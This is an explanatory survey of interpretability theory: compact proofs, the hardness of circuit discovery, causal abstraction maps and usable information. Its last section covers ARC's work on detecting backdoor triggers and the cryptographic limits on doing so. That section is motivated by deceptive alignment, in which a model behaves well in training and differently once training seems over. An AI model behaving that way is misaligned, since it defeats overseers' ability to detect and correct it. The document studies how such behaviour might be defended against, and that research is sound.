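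This leaves at most 64^3 × 4 combinations, about a million. The proof requires O(v^3·k^2) operations, so the researchers call it cubic. It takes about 2^25 FLOPs (34 million) and certifies an accuracy of 95.3% on average. The network answers almost all of the remaining 4.7% of sequences correctly, but they fail the worst-case check. The same strategy works on longer sequences, and for K = 20 it certifies 88.4% in under two minutes.

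The formulas understate how much computation the cubic proof saves. With v = 64, k = 4 and d = 32, they come to 2^37 for brute force and 2^22 for the cubic proof, a factor of about 33,000. The FLOP counts differ by a factor of about 4 million, because the constant the formulas omit is about 1,000 for brute force and about 8 for the cubic proof.

### Dropping the triples

To get below v^3, the program can't go through triples at all. The sub-cubic proofs avoid this with three further ideas.

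The first uses the steep rise of the attention weights. If the maximum exceeds the other numbers by a large enough gap, the exact values of the others hardly matter, so the program can check only the worst of them instead of each in turn. In the network the researchers studied most closely, gaps of 1 to 5 were usually enough, and relying on them meant giving up on about 6.9% of sequences.

The second idea is to take worst cases separately. The maximum affects the output through the attention head, while the last number also affects it through a connection that bypasses the head. The program finds the worst effect that any last number could have through the bypass and adds it to the effect of each maximum, so it doesn't have to add the two effects for every pair of numbers.

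Taking the worst case of each effect separately can be far too pessimistic when both depend on the same quantity. Suppose one effect is y and the other is −y, where y lies between 0 and 10. Their sum is always 0, but their separate minimums are 0 and −10, so the program would report −10. The third idea is to move the part that depends on y from one effect into the other before taking minimums. This raises what the proof certifies from 34.9% to 70.2% for about the same number of FLOPs.

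A more detailed explanation allows one more shortcut. The attention scores form a 64 × 64 table, with a row for each possible last number and a column for each number it might attend to. The rows are nearly identical, and a single component, which measures the size of the attended number, is about 620 times stronger than the next. The program can therefore use that component and bound the rest without computing the whole table.

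| Proof | Cost | FLOPs | Certified accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | O(v^(k+1)·k·d) | 2^47 | 99.9% | 2^30 |
| Cubic | O(v^3·k^2) | 2^25 | 95.3% | 2^14 |
| Sub-cubic | O(v^2·k^2 + v^2·d) | 2^21 | 70.2% | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic, attention simplified | O(v^2·k^2 + v·d^2 + v^2·d) | 2^22 | 67.5% | 2^12 |
| Sub-cubic, attention simplified further | O(v^2·k^2 + v·d + v^2·d) | 2^21 | 31.6% | 2^12 |

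Simplifying the attention scores reduces that part of the network from v^2·d steps to v·d^2, but the total number of FLOPs goes up. With v = 64 and d = 32, the change only halves the term, and the larger constant probably cancels the gain. The remaining v^2·d in the formula comes from the rest of the network, mainly the copying step, which the researchers could not shorten.

Proof length also leaves out the work of finding the proof. A naive search for the right gaps takes longer than the brute-force proof, but only storing and verifying the gaps adds to the proof's length. Proof length therefore measures how hard an explanation is to check. ARC's second bet, that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than finding the behaviour, is about how much work the search takes.

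### Length against tightness

Gross and colleagues ran brute force, the cubic proof and 100 variants of the sub-cubic proof on all 151 networks. Shorter proofs gave looser bounds. To measure how much understanding each proof uses, they counted its unexplained dimensions, meaning the free parameters someone would still need to describe the network's behaviour after accepting the proof's assumptions. Brute force leaves 64 output values free for each of 64^4 inputs, which makes 2^30 unexplained dimensions. Proofs that left fewer dimensions unexplained tended to be shorter.

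Across all proof strategies, more understanding went with worse bounds, but within a single type of proof, networks that fitted the explanation more closely got better bounds. Gross and colleagues describe this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups reverses when the groups are pooled. A more compressed description usually loses more detail, so a fair comparison between two explanations has to hold either the length or the bound fixed.

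*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation on accuracy and simplicity. But the evidence from Max-of-K is limited. The researchers already understood the task, and they acknowledge that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights about the networks.

### How small errors accumulate

Gross and colleagues name the accumulation of small unexplained errors as a key obstacle. The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. The researchers removed the parts they understood from each matrix, which left four matrices that looked like noise. The program has to bound how far the product of these leftovers could shift the comparison between two numbers. On the scale of this calculation, neighbouring numbers differ by about 7.

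In the network they studied most closely, multiplying the four leftover matrices together shows that the largest shift is 1.85, about a quarter of the difference between neighbours. But a shorter proof has to avoid that multiplication. If the program instead bounds how much each matrix can stretch a vector and multiplies the four bounds, the result is 43, enough to confuse numbers six apart. A method that takes less computation, because it only adds up squared entries, gives 2,732. That is equivalent to about 390 steps, although the smallest and largest numbers are only 63 steps apart.

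These bounds are so loose because they allow for the most damaging direction of each matrix lining up with that of the next. In the trained network the directions mostly don't line up, but the program can't rely on this without a reason. Better techniques reduced the bound to 5.67. When the researchers also required time linear in the number of weights, their best bound was 97, and proofs of this kind certify only 31.6% on average.

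When the researchers filled the leftover matrices with random entries of similar size, the largest shift was about 1.31, not far from the shift with the real matrices. They speculate that there is often no short, human-readable account of why noise doesn't accumulate. If so, a worst-case proof may have to stay long or loose even when people understand everything else about a network. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with heuristic ones about typical behaviour, the approach used in mechanistic estimators.

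### Other tasks and larger models

Yip and colleagues extended the method to a transformer with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that the Max-of-K networks lack. Their networks add two numbers and output the remainder after division by 59. They found that each of the 512 neurons in effect contributes the area of one rectangle under a curve, so their sum approximates an integral with a known value. The curve's slope never exceeds 2, so the rectangles' widths limit the error, and computing that limit takes one pass through the neurons. The proven limit is 48% to 70% of the integral's typical size, whereas the true error is 3% to 5%. A limit below 100% is somewhat informative, but most of the network's precision remains unexplained.

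Wu and colleagues used proofs to compare rival explanations. They trained 100 networks to combine permutations of five objects. There are 120 such permutations, so there are 14,400 pairs to check. In their explanation, a network is approximately symmetric in each of its two inputs. An exactly symmetric version would have the same margin between the right answer and the best wrong one on every pair, so one forward pass is enough to find it. The program then bounds how far the real network departs from the symmetric version, and counts the pairs on which the margin exceeds the departure.

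This proof certified at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks. An earlier explanation by other researchers, based on how individual neurons respond to groups of permutations, gave a bound of 0% for every network. Closer inspection showed that many of the networks where the new proof also failed did deviate from the explanation. Wu and colleagues nevertheless treat a vacuous bound as only weak evidence against an explanation, because the people who translated it into a proof may have been more pessimistic than necessary.

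The new proof was only about three times faster than brute force, taking 0.75 seconds instead of 2.20. The growth rates suggest a factor of 120, since brute force takes time proportional to 120^3 and the new proof takes time proportional to 120^2.

In all this work, people had to write a new proof by hand for each kind of network. Talk slides from the Topos Institute (2024) list automating the proofs as an open problem, along with noise and computation that grows exponentially with the number of layers. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) addresses the first of these problems with a general recipe for turning a crosscoder into a proof. A crosscoder is an auxiliary network that learns to describe another network's activity at many layers at once, as a combination of a few features. Someone could reuse the recipe for any network that has a crosscoder.

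The recipe limits the error at layer l by

ε_l = K_l · ε_(l−1) + δ_l,

where K_l is the most that the layer can magnify a difference and δ_l is the new error that the layer introduces. If K were 3 in each of ten layers, an error at the start could grow 59,049-fold. For complete models the resulting bounds are still vacuous, although the researchers obtain informative ones for single MLP layers.

Part of δ_l comes from features that interact inside a neuron. In a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the strongest feature accounted, on average, for 30% of a neuron's input. Penalising interactions while training the crosscoder raised this to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy. This reduces the error, but nobody has yet used the method to certify a language model.

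### The difficulty of finding circuits

Researchers often explain a behaviour by finding a circuit, a small set of neurons that produces it. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) analyse how much computation this search takes in the worst case for multilayer perceptrons, which are also a component of transformers. Their basic question is whether a network contains a circuit of at most u neurons that, on its own, gives the same output as the full network.

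A brute-force search would test every subset of neurons, and a network with only 100 neurons already has 2^100 of them. Adolfi and colleagues show that several versions of the question are intractable:

| Question | For one given input | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Does a circuit of at most u neurons reproduce the output? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many such circuits are there? | #P-complete | #P-hard |
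| Does removing some set of at most u neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Which circuit reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron known to be essential to it? | Polynomial time | Open |

The NP-complete questions are as hard as satisfiability, but checking a proposed answer takes only one forward pass. Problems in Σ₂ᵖ can be harder, because checking a proposed circuit may require searching all possible inputs. Problems in #P involve counting solutions. The first question remains hard even for shallow networks, and even if a circuit somewhat larger than the smallest one is acceptable.

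The question in the last row is easy because it requires less. It can be answered by removing neurons one at a time until the output changes. The circuit just before the last removal still works, and the last neuron removed is essential to it. For 1,000 neurons this takes at most 1,000 runs, although the circuit may contain many unnecessary neurons. Adolfi and colleagues think this explains the mixed record of popular automated methods, which also remove one component at a time. These methods can find circuits that work on the inputs tested, but the circuits aren't guaranteed to be small or to work on other inputs.

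Worst-case hardness means that no efficient method succeeds on every network, unless P equals NP. Researchers typically prove it by translating hard puzzles into networks, and training may never produce networks like these. Adolfi and colleagues allow for this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it, since existing methods often find circuits that are unfaithful or needlessly large. They still argue that hardness "should not paralyze efforts" to interpret networks. Satisfiability solvers often handle large practical instances despite the same worst-case hardness, and researchers can translate the NP-complete questions about a single input into satisfiability problems.

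Some questions also become feasible to answer when the relevant part of the network is small. For example, checking whether removing any combination of neurons from a set of 20 changes an output takes about a million runs, however large the rest of the network is.

Two projects obtain guarantees for narrower questions. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) finds circuits with provable guarantees in vision models, using programs that verify properties of neural networks. *Certified Circuits* (2026) guarantees that a circuit stays stable when the set of example inputs changes, but only for specified kinds of change and relative to a particular dataset.

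The hardness results also assume that the search starts from the finished weights alone, so they do not directly rule out ARC's hope of finding an explanation alongside the network during training.

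## Mapping a network to an algorithm: when an unlimited translator proves too much

Finding a circuit shows which neurons produce a behaviour, but not which algorithm they carry out. Researchers test claims about the algorithm using causal abstraction. Under this definition, a network implements an algorithm if some map links the network's internal states to the algorithm's variables, and changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. Every step of an explanation adds to the length of a compact proof, but causal abstraction doesn't account for the complexity of the map. If the map can be arbitrarily complicated, almost any network implements almost any algorithm for its task.

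### Swapping part of a computation

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates the definition with a task from psychology. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether both pairs match or neither does. The answer is yes for a pair of triangles and a pair of stars, and also for a triangle with a circle and a star with a square. A simple algorithm computes one variable per pair, which records whether the two objects match, and then compares the two variables.

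In a small handmade network for this task, with inputs x₁ to x₄, one neuron computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) and another computes max(0, x₂ − x₁). Both are 0 when x₁ equals x₂, and otherwise exactly one is positive, so together they can represent the variable "the first pair matches".

To test this, a researcher runs the network on a base input and a source input. Suppose the base has a matching first pair and a mismatched second pair, so its answer is no. The source has a mismatched first pair. The researcher copies the two neurons' values from the source run into the base run and lets the network finish. The same swap in the algorithm makes both pairs "mismatched" and changes the answer to yes. If the network's answer also changes to yes, it passes. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree.

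Trained networks rarely keep a variable in its own neurons. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, an invertible function that re-expresses a layer's activations in new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates, then apply the inverse to get ordinary activations back. Distributed alignment search trains the map, usually a rotation, by gradient descent to make as many swaps as possible agree with the algorithm. In a network trained on the pairs task, no set of neurons matched the algorithm's variables, but a rotation was enough to reveal them.

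### Why an unrestricted map exists

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if a network solves a task, then for every algorithm that solves the same task there is an alignment map on which all swaps agree. The theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts and digital images can.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
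- At every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a coordinate of its own, in the right order, with a spare coordinate in every layer.
- The network gives the right output on every input.

Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random real-valued weights satisfies the second assumption with probability 1. The third assumption can fail for language models with large vocabularies, though apparently it rarely does.

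Each input produces its own pattern of activations, so the proof can build a map that puts a real number unique to that pattern in every new coordinate. The real numbers are uncountable, so there are enough of them for the countably many patterns. Each coordinate therefore identifies the entire input. The coordinate assigned to "the first pair matches" determines whether the first pair matches, but it would determine any other variable equally well.

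A swap then produces a mixture in which one coordinate identifies the source input and the others identify the base. Ordinary inputs never produce such mixtures, so the map's inverse can send them almost anywhere. The proof defines the inverse so that it sends each mixture to activations that make the network produce the algorithm's output for that mixture. The map therefore determines the answer before the network's remaining layers run.

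With a million possible inputs and one variable to swap, there are about a trillion mixtures, and the inverse must specify where each one goes. The map is in effect a lookup table, so we can't infer from its existence how the network solves the task.

### Perfect scores on untrained networks

A map that exists in theory may be impossible to find by training. To test whether this protects researchers in practice, Sutter and colleagues trained maps on Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is Juana. The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second.

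The researchers swapped half of the coordinates in a middle layer. Their most flexible maps were invertible neural networks of up to eight layers, trained on a million swaps. These maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on models with random weights, which could not do the task. The theorem does not cover this case, since it assumes a network that gives the right answers.

The 410-million-parameter model started to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the eight-layer map scored almost perfectly from step 0. A rotation's score rose roughly in line with the model's performance. On the pairs task, where guessing gives 50%, flexible maps scored more than 80% on small untrained networks.

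In another experiment, the task was to compute "(a and b) or (b and c)", which is logically the same as "b and (a or c)". One algorithm computes "a and b" and "b and c" as intermediate variables, and the other computes "b" and "a or c". The researchers trained a network specifically to use the first algorithm, so they knew which one was right. At the network's second layer, a rotation gave a nearly perfect score for the first algorithm and about 75% for the second. With a flexible map, both scores were close to perfect, so the test could no longer identify the algorithm the network was trained to use.

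The perfect scores on untrained models probably depended on memorising names. The test sentences were new, but their names had also appeared in training. When the researchers tested with different names, no map they tried worked on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, a flexible map still scored perfectly and a rotation did fairly well.

Training also fails to find some maps that the theorem guarantees. For the pairs task, one candidate algorithm copies the first object into a variable and does everything else in one step. Flexible maps never got far above 50% accuracy for this algorithm when they had 1.28 million swaps to fit, but the same kind of map fitted more than 99% of 1,000 swaps. Limits on the map's size and training already acted as a resource bound, although nobody chose them for that purpose.

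### Probing and usable information

Probing, an older method, has the same weakness. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a fact from a network's activations, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural. If the probe is accurate, the activations contain the fact. But a more powerful probe can extract more facts, and it may be doing the computation that researchers credit to the network.

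Information theory shows what happens without a limit. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. According to the data processing inequality, applying a function t to X can't increase it:

I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y).

A layer's activations are a function of the input text, so they contain no more information about the subject than the text does. If different texts always produce different activations, the activations contain all of the text's information, and an unlimited probe would do equally well on the text, on the activations of a trained network and on those of a network with random weights. If a layer loses information, the probe can detect the loss, but it still can't detect anything the network has computed about the subject.

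Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, put the limit into the definition of information. They start from a set V of predictors that an observer is able to use. Each predictor assigns probabilities to the values of Y, and its loss is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true value. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest loss that predictors in V can achieve, or approach, when they see X. H_V(Y) is the lowest loss when they don't. The usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

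I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information.

An encrypted bit shows how the two can differ. Let Y be a random bit and k a random key bit. The encrypted bit c equals Y if k is 0 and the opposite of Y if k is 1. Suppose the observer's predictors can only turn a weighted sum of their input bits into a probability.

| What the observer sees | Mutual information with Y | Usable information |
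|---|---|---|
| c | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| c and k | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| c, k and the decrypted bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Together, c and k determine Y. But an observer limited to a weighted sum of the two can't work it out, because a positive weight on c helps when k is 0 and hurts equally when k is 1. The observer's best option is to predict 50% every time, which gives a loss of 1 bit, the same as without seeing c or k. If a network layer computes the decrypted bit, the observer can put all the weight on that bit and bring the loss as close to 0 as desired. The layer has created one bit of usable information, whereas the data processing inequality rules out creating mutual information this way.

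Intermediate values are possible too. If the best available predictor is right 90% of the time and assigns each answer a probability of 90%, its loss is 0.47 bits and the usable information is 0.53 bits.

With a one-bit key, a slightly stronger observer could decrypt the bit without help. Xu and colleagues consider a more realistic case, a message encrypted with RSA, a standard method whose security depends on the attacker's limited computing power. The encrypted message has the same mutual information with its topic as the original text, but almost no usable information for a program that processes ordinary language. Abram Demski's example of an encrypted book that its owner can't read makes the same point about knowledge.

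Usable information can also depend on direction. Multiplying two large primes is easy but recovering them from the product is believed to be hard, so an observer limited to polynomial time can predict the product from the primes far better than the primes from the product. Limiting the observer also makes information easier to estimate. Mutual information is notoriously difficult to estimate from samples of high-dimensional data, but Xu and colleagues prove that the error in estimating usable information shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of samples, provided V is simple enough.

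With this definition, a probe can measure how much easier each layer of the network makes it to read a fact. The answer still depends on V. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) accordingly describes usable information as "observer-relative", and researchers on probing never agreed on how to choose the observer. Sutter and colleagues list several proposals, including correcting for how much a probe can memorise, reporting accuracy together with complexity, and counting the bits needed to describe the probe.

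A probe also can't show that the network uses a fact it contains. Researchers turned to causal abstraction partly for this reason, since a swap changes the network's behaviour. But the theorem about unrestricted maps shows that the map still needs a bound even when researchers intervene on the network.

### Rocks and waterfalls

The philosophers Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) raised this problem decades earlier. They argued that if implementing a program only requires a mapping between physical states and the program's states, then a rock or a wall implements every program. They concluded that computation alone can't explain the mind.

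Aaronson presents the argument with a waterfall. Suppose that three initial states, A, B and C, lead to the final states P, Q and R. If we label the initial states 1, 2 and 3 and the final states 2, 3 and 1, the waterfall adds one on a clock with three hours. If we label the final states 3, 1 and 2, it subtracts one. If the waterfall has enough states, we can also label them so that it computes chess moves.

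David Chalmers replied in 1996 that a real implementation must also reproduce the program's parts and the causal relations between them, including what would have happened under other circumstances. A waterfall with arbitrary labels seems to fail this requirement. Causal abstraction makes the requirement precise, but Geiger and colleagues point out that the theorem on alignment maps brings the difficulty back in a stronger form. The unrestricted map respects the algorithm's parts and gets every swap right, yet the result is still trivial.

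Aaronson's 2011 reply concerns computation rather than causation. To use a waterfall to choose chess moves, someone would need one efficient program to turn a chess position into an initial state of the water and another to turn the final state into a good move. Aaronson considers it overwhelmingly likely that these programs would have to solve the chess problem themselves. He conjectures that for any chess program that uses a waterfall, there is an equally good one that doesn't and that needs similar time and memory. If so, the waterfall contributes nothing to the computation, regardless of who observes it.

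He draws the same lesson as from the hardest problems in P, where theorists had to limit the computing power of the algorithm that uses the solver. A claim that two computations are equivalent is meaningful only if translating between them takes less computing power than solving either problem directly.

One might object that this depends on a "reasonable" way of describing the water's states, since a description could already contain the best chess move. Aaronson answers that every computational problem comes with a commitment about how to write its inputs and outputs. Factoring, for example, would be trivial if people wrote each number as a list of its prime factors, so what people call factoring excludes that way of writing numbers.

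The unrestricted alignment map clearly fails Aaronson's test, because it computes the algorithm's answer for every swap. The experiments on Pythia are less clear, because deciding who gave the mango to whom only requires comparing names, and a map that is an eight-layer neural network may well be able to do that. A rotation can't do it on its own. Untrained models also provide a practical version of the test. If a map scores as well with a random network as with a trained one, the training contributed nothing to the score.

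Aaronson's reply does not specify how weak the translator must be for a particular network. It relies on a conjecture and compares classes of problems whose size can grow without limit, whereas an interpretability researcher has one network and often an easy task.

### Choosing a bound and defending it

Researchers usually restrict the translator to rotations or other linear maps. One argument for this is that later parts of the network can probably read a variable easily if a linear map can. Many studies have also found linear representations of variables such as sentiment and grammatical number. But some small recurrent networks store sequences in a way that no linear map can separate, and language models appear to represent days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. Geiger and colleagues know of no case in which a pretrained large language model stores a causal variable non-linearly,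 though researchers who mostly use linear tools would be unlikely to find one.

The dilemma in the title of the 2025 paper is that a strict bound can miss an algorithm the network really uses, while a loose bound can find one it doesn't. The researchers intuitively find the results from rotations on Pythia more believable, because the scores followed the model's performance, but they admit that they can't justify this formally. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that even they can contribute part of the answer.

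Linear maps can also match a network to an algorithm it doesn't implement. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding to a language model a neuron that records whether a sentence's subject is a man or a woman. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before. A linear map can still combine this neuron with the direction in the activations that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Swapping the combined coordinate then makes the subject's gender appear to determine the verb's number, as in "the woman are".

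They prove that such an invertible linear map exists whenever one direction in the activations separates the inputs into two groups, another direction controls the output, and the groups are compact enough compared with the distance between them. The two directions need not be causally connected. In Pythia-1b, a model with about a billion parameters, the researchers trained a map that produced the false link between gender and verb number. The map was a rotation followed by a linear transformation of only two coordinates.

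A mapping is more worrying when a researcher might believe it. To add 27 and 64, people carry a one because 7 + 4 is more than 9. If Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, has a variable for the carry, replacing its value with the one from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Researchers could not find such a variable using rotations, but they did using the slightly more flexible map. They then deleted the two dimensions they had found. The model's accuracy on two-digit sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. The model hardly needed the supposed carry variable to add, which is strong evidence that the variable is not real. It is not proof, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The model may also have a real carry variable stored non-linearly.

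Limiting the map's computing power doesn't prevent this error, though it does rule out the lookup-table map, which computes the answer itself. The map in the carry example computes almost nothing, but it connects two parts of the network that the network itself doesn't connect. Aaronson's condition therefore seems necessary for a meaningful claim, but it is not sufficient.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) restricts linear maps further. It requires the maps to and from the higher-level description to have an operator norm of at most 1, which means they can't lengthen any vector. This prevents a map from amplifying a faint signal until it controls the output. If an invertible map and its inverse both satisfy the limit, the map can only be a rotation or a reflection. But *Parasite Features* also proves a version of its theorem for rotations, under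 stricter conditions, so the limit should make false links rarer but not rule them out.

In the 2026 paper, Sutter and colleagues instead keep flexible maps and check the features they find with them. Besides deleting the dimensions, they moved activations to many points in the two-dimensional space and recorded how the output changed. For the false features, the inputs differed along one direction and the output changed along a perpendicular one. For a real feature, subject-verb number agreement, each group of inputs already lay in the region that produced its own output.

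Geiger and colleagues do not think triviality makes a definition defective. They accept unrestricted maps as a minimal notion of implementation, because such a map would let someone control the network in every way the algorithm describes. But they think it lacks explanatory value. People want explanations so they can predict what a system will do in new situations or after more training, and a map built for a fixed list of inputs cannot help with that. They would choose the bound based on which maps lead to good predictions, and they expect it to differ between brains and artificial networks and between tasks.

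The test with new names supports this proposal because it separated the trained model from the untrained one, which the ordinary test did not. But researchers still have to decide what counts as a new situation. The untrained model passed on new sentences with familiar names, so a researcher who tested only those would have attributed to it an algorithm it had not learned.

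## Detecting a hidden backdoor: the answer depends on the defender's computing power

Backdoor detection remains a meaningful problem when computation is unlimited, unlike the claim that a network implements an algorithm, which becomes empty with an unlimited translator. A backdoor is an alteration that makes a model behave differently on a secret trigger and normally on almost every other input. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) proves that a defender with unlimited computation can detect a trigger if the alteration affects few enough inputs. For some kinds of function, however, a defender limited to polynomial time can hardly do better than guess.

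The motivation for studying backdoor detection is deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model behaves well in training and badly once it finds signs that training is over. *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* (Hilton, 2024) explains that current training methods are good at improving average behaviour but give little assurance about the worst case.

### The game

In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that some backdoors are undetectable to any efficient algorithm that examines only the model. ARC's researchers therefore give the defender the easier task of deciding whether a particular input is the trigger. A developer monitoring a running model has the same task.

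The game uses a class of functions that read n bits and output 0 or 1, such as all circuits up to a certain size.

1. The attacker chooses a probability distribution D over inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. A random draw from D determines the trigger x*.
3. The attacker, who now knows x*, chooses an altered function f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on x*, but on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from D.
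4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a new random input or f* with x*.
5. The defender accepts or rejects. Accepting wins in the first case and rejecting wins in the second.

The defender sees the function's full description and can draw more random inputs from D. The attacker knows the defender's strategy. A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some defender strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, compared with 1/2 for guessing.

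The order of the first three steps is essential. Suppose each function in the class outputs 1 on exactly one input, and D gives all inputs the same probability. The attacker commits to f before learning the trigger, so f* almost always has to be the function that outputs 1 on x*. The defender can reject whenever the output is 1 and be wrong only about once in 2^n games.

If the attacker could choose f after seeing the trigger, f could be the function that outputs 1 on x*, and f* could output 1 on some other random input. In both cases the defender would then see a function that outputs 1 on one random input, together with a second, unrelated random input, so no amount of computation would help the defender tell the cases apart.

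### The unlimited defender

The result for unlimited defenders depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which measures how flexible a class of functions is. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs to which functions in the class can assign 0s and 1s in every possible way. In the class above, any single input can get a 0 or a 1. No function outputs 1 on two inputs, so no pair of inputs can get every assignment, and the VC dimension is 1.

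A slightly richer class contains the functions that output 1 on all numbers between some a and b, and 0 elsewhere. These functions can label the numbers 3 and 8 in all four ways. But they can't give three increasing numbers the labels 1, 0, 1, so the VC dimension of the class is 2. The VC dimension of neural networks is similar to their number of parameters, according to ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*.

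If d is the VC dimension, the highest confidence any defender can guarantee is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". Detection therefore becomes reliable when ε is much smaller than 1/d.

The defender predicts what the original function would have output on the given input. A classical algorithm by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth can predict a function's value on a new random input from m − 1 labelled examples, with an error rate of at most d/m. The defender uses the received function to label random inputs, runs the algorithm, and compares its prediction for the given input with the received function's output. If they differ, the input is probably the trigger.

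The labels may come from f*, and an example on which f and f* disagree could make the prediction wrong. With m around 1/(5ε), a sample has at most a 1/5 chance of containing such an example. The defender repeats the procedure with new samples and takes a majority vote, which makes the probability of this error as small as desired.

The proof gives a failure probability of about 15dε, which is 1.5% if d is a million and ε is one in a billion. With these values, each prediction takes 200 million examples. With 2,000 votes, enough to make spoiled samples negligible, the defender evaluates the function 400 billion times to check one input. The prediction algorithm also has to search through the ways of orienting the edges of a graph, which takes exponential time.

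When ε is around 1/d or larger, even this defender can fail. Functions in the class can label some set of d inputs in every possible way, so changing the label of one of those inputs produces a function that looks as ordinary as the original. When ε is much smaller, the attacker has to use a function that is unusual for its class, and the vote recovers a more typical one. Averaging over many functions close to the one received works almost as well.

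### Learning as a polynomial-time defence

A class is efficiently defendable if a polynomial-time strategy can reach any desired confidence when ε is below a threshold that shrinks only polynomially. The limit on ε is necessary because even a defender with unlimited computing power loses when ε is too large.

Christiano and colleagues prove that every efficiently PAC (probably approximately correct) learnable class is efficiently defendable. For such a class, a polynomial-time algorithm can, with high probability, learn a close approximation to any function in the class from random labelled examples. The defender uses this algorithm in place of the exponential one and votes as before.

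One learnable class consists of rules that output 1 when certain input bits are all 1. The learner starts by assuming every bit is required and drops any bit that is 0 in an example with output 1. A defender can learn the rule this way several times and check whether most versions agree with the function on the suspicious input.

A class can also be defendable without being learnable. Christiano and colleagues construct one from random functions, each with one input written into its description as a special case. Nobody can learn a random function from a few examples, but the defender only has to check whether the given input is the special case. These functions need either an exponentially large lookup table or access to an outside source of random values. The researchers conjecture that an example with ordinary, efficient functions exists.

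### Why general circuits are different

Polynomial-size Boolean circuits are not efficiently defendable if two cryptographic assumptions hold:

- One-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but that no efficient algorithm can reverse on typical outputs.
- Efficient indistinguishability obfuscation exists. This is a method of rewriting circuits without changing what they compute. If two circuits of the same size always give the same outputs, no efficient algorithm can tell which one a rewritten circuit came from.

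Under these assumptions, an attacker can alter a circuit on a single input out of 2^n, and no polynomial-time defender wins noticeably more than half the time. The proof shows how to turn a successful defender into an algorithm that either distinguishes rewritten versions of equivalent circuits or predicts a bit that should look random, and the assumptions rule out both.

A defender with unlimited computing power easily wins the same game. Suppose the circuits take 100-bit inputs and each can be described in a million bits. There are then at most 2^1,000,000 circuits, so the VC dimension is at most a million. With ε = 2^−100, the unlimited defender fails less than once in 10^22 games. But the theorem about polynomial-time defenders is asymptotic, so it does not establish whether 100-bit inputs are enough to defeat a real polynomial-time defender.

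Some assumption of this kind is necessary, because if P equalled NP, a computer could efficiently find a small circuit that fits any set of examples from another small circuit. Polynomial-size circuits would then be learnable, and therefore defendable.

### The assumptions after December 2026

Obfuscation is by far the less secure of the two assumptions. In 2001 researchers proved that perfect obfuscation, which would reveal nothing about a program except its outputs, is impossible. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin writes in *Obfuscation* (2026) that attempts to achieve a weaker kind, indistinguishability obfuscation, then took about twenty years. Many early constructions relied on assumptions invented for the purpose, and cryptographers broke several of them.

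Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, gave a construction based on four problems that people had studied for other reasons:

| Assumption | What efficient algorithms supposedly cannot do |
|---|---|
| Diffie–Hellman in bilinear groups | Given g^x and g^y, distinguish g^(xy) from a random element of the group |
| Learning with errors | Distinguish random numbers from the results of linear equations that all contain small errors |
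| Learning parity with noise | Do the same when only a few results contain errors, but these can be large |
| Local pseudorandom generators | Distinguish random bits from a longer string computed from a short one, although each output bit depends on only a few input bits |

Later constructions need fewer assumptions. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from LPN over F_p, DLIN, and PRGs in NC^0* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2021) drops the learning with errors assumption. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Bilinear Maps and LPN Variants* (Ragavan, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2024) replaces the local generators with a second version of learning parity with noise. All three constructions need bilinear groups, which cryptographers build from elliptic curves.

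This dependence became a concern on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed on the discovery and advised assuming that it affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves.

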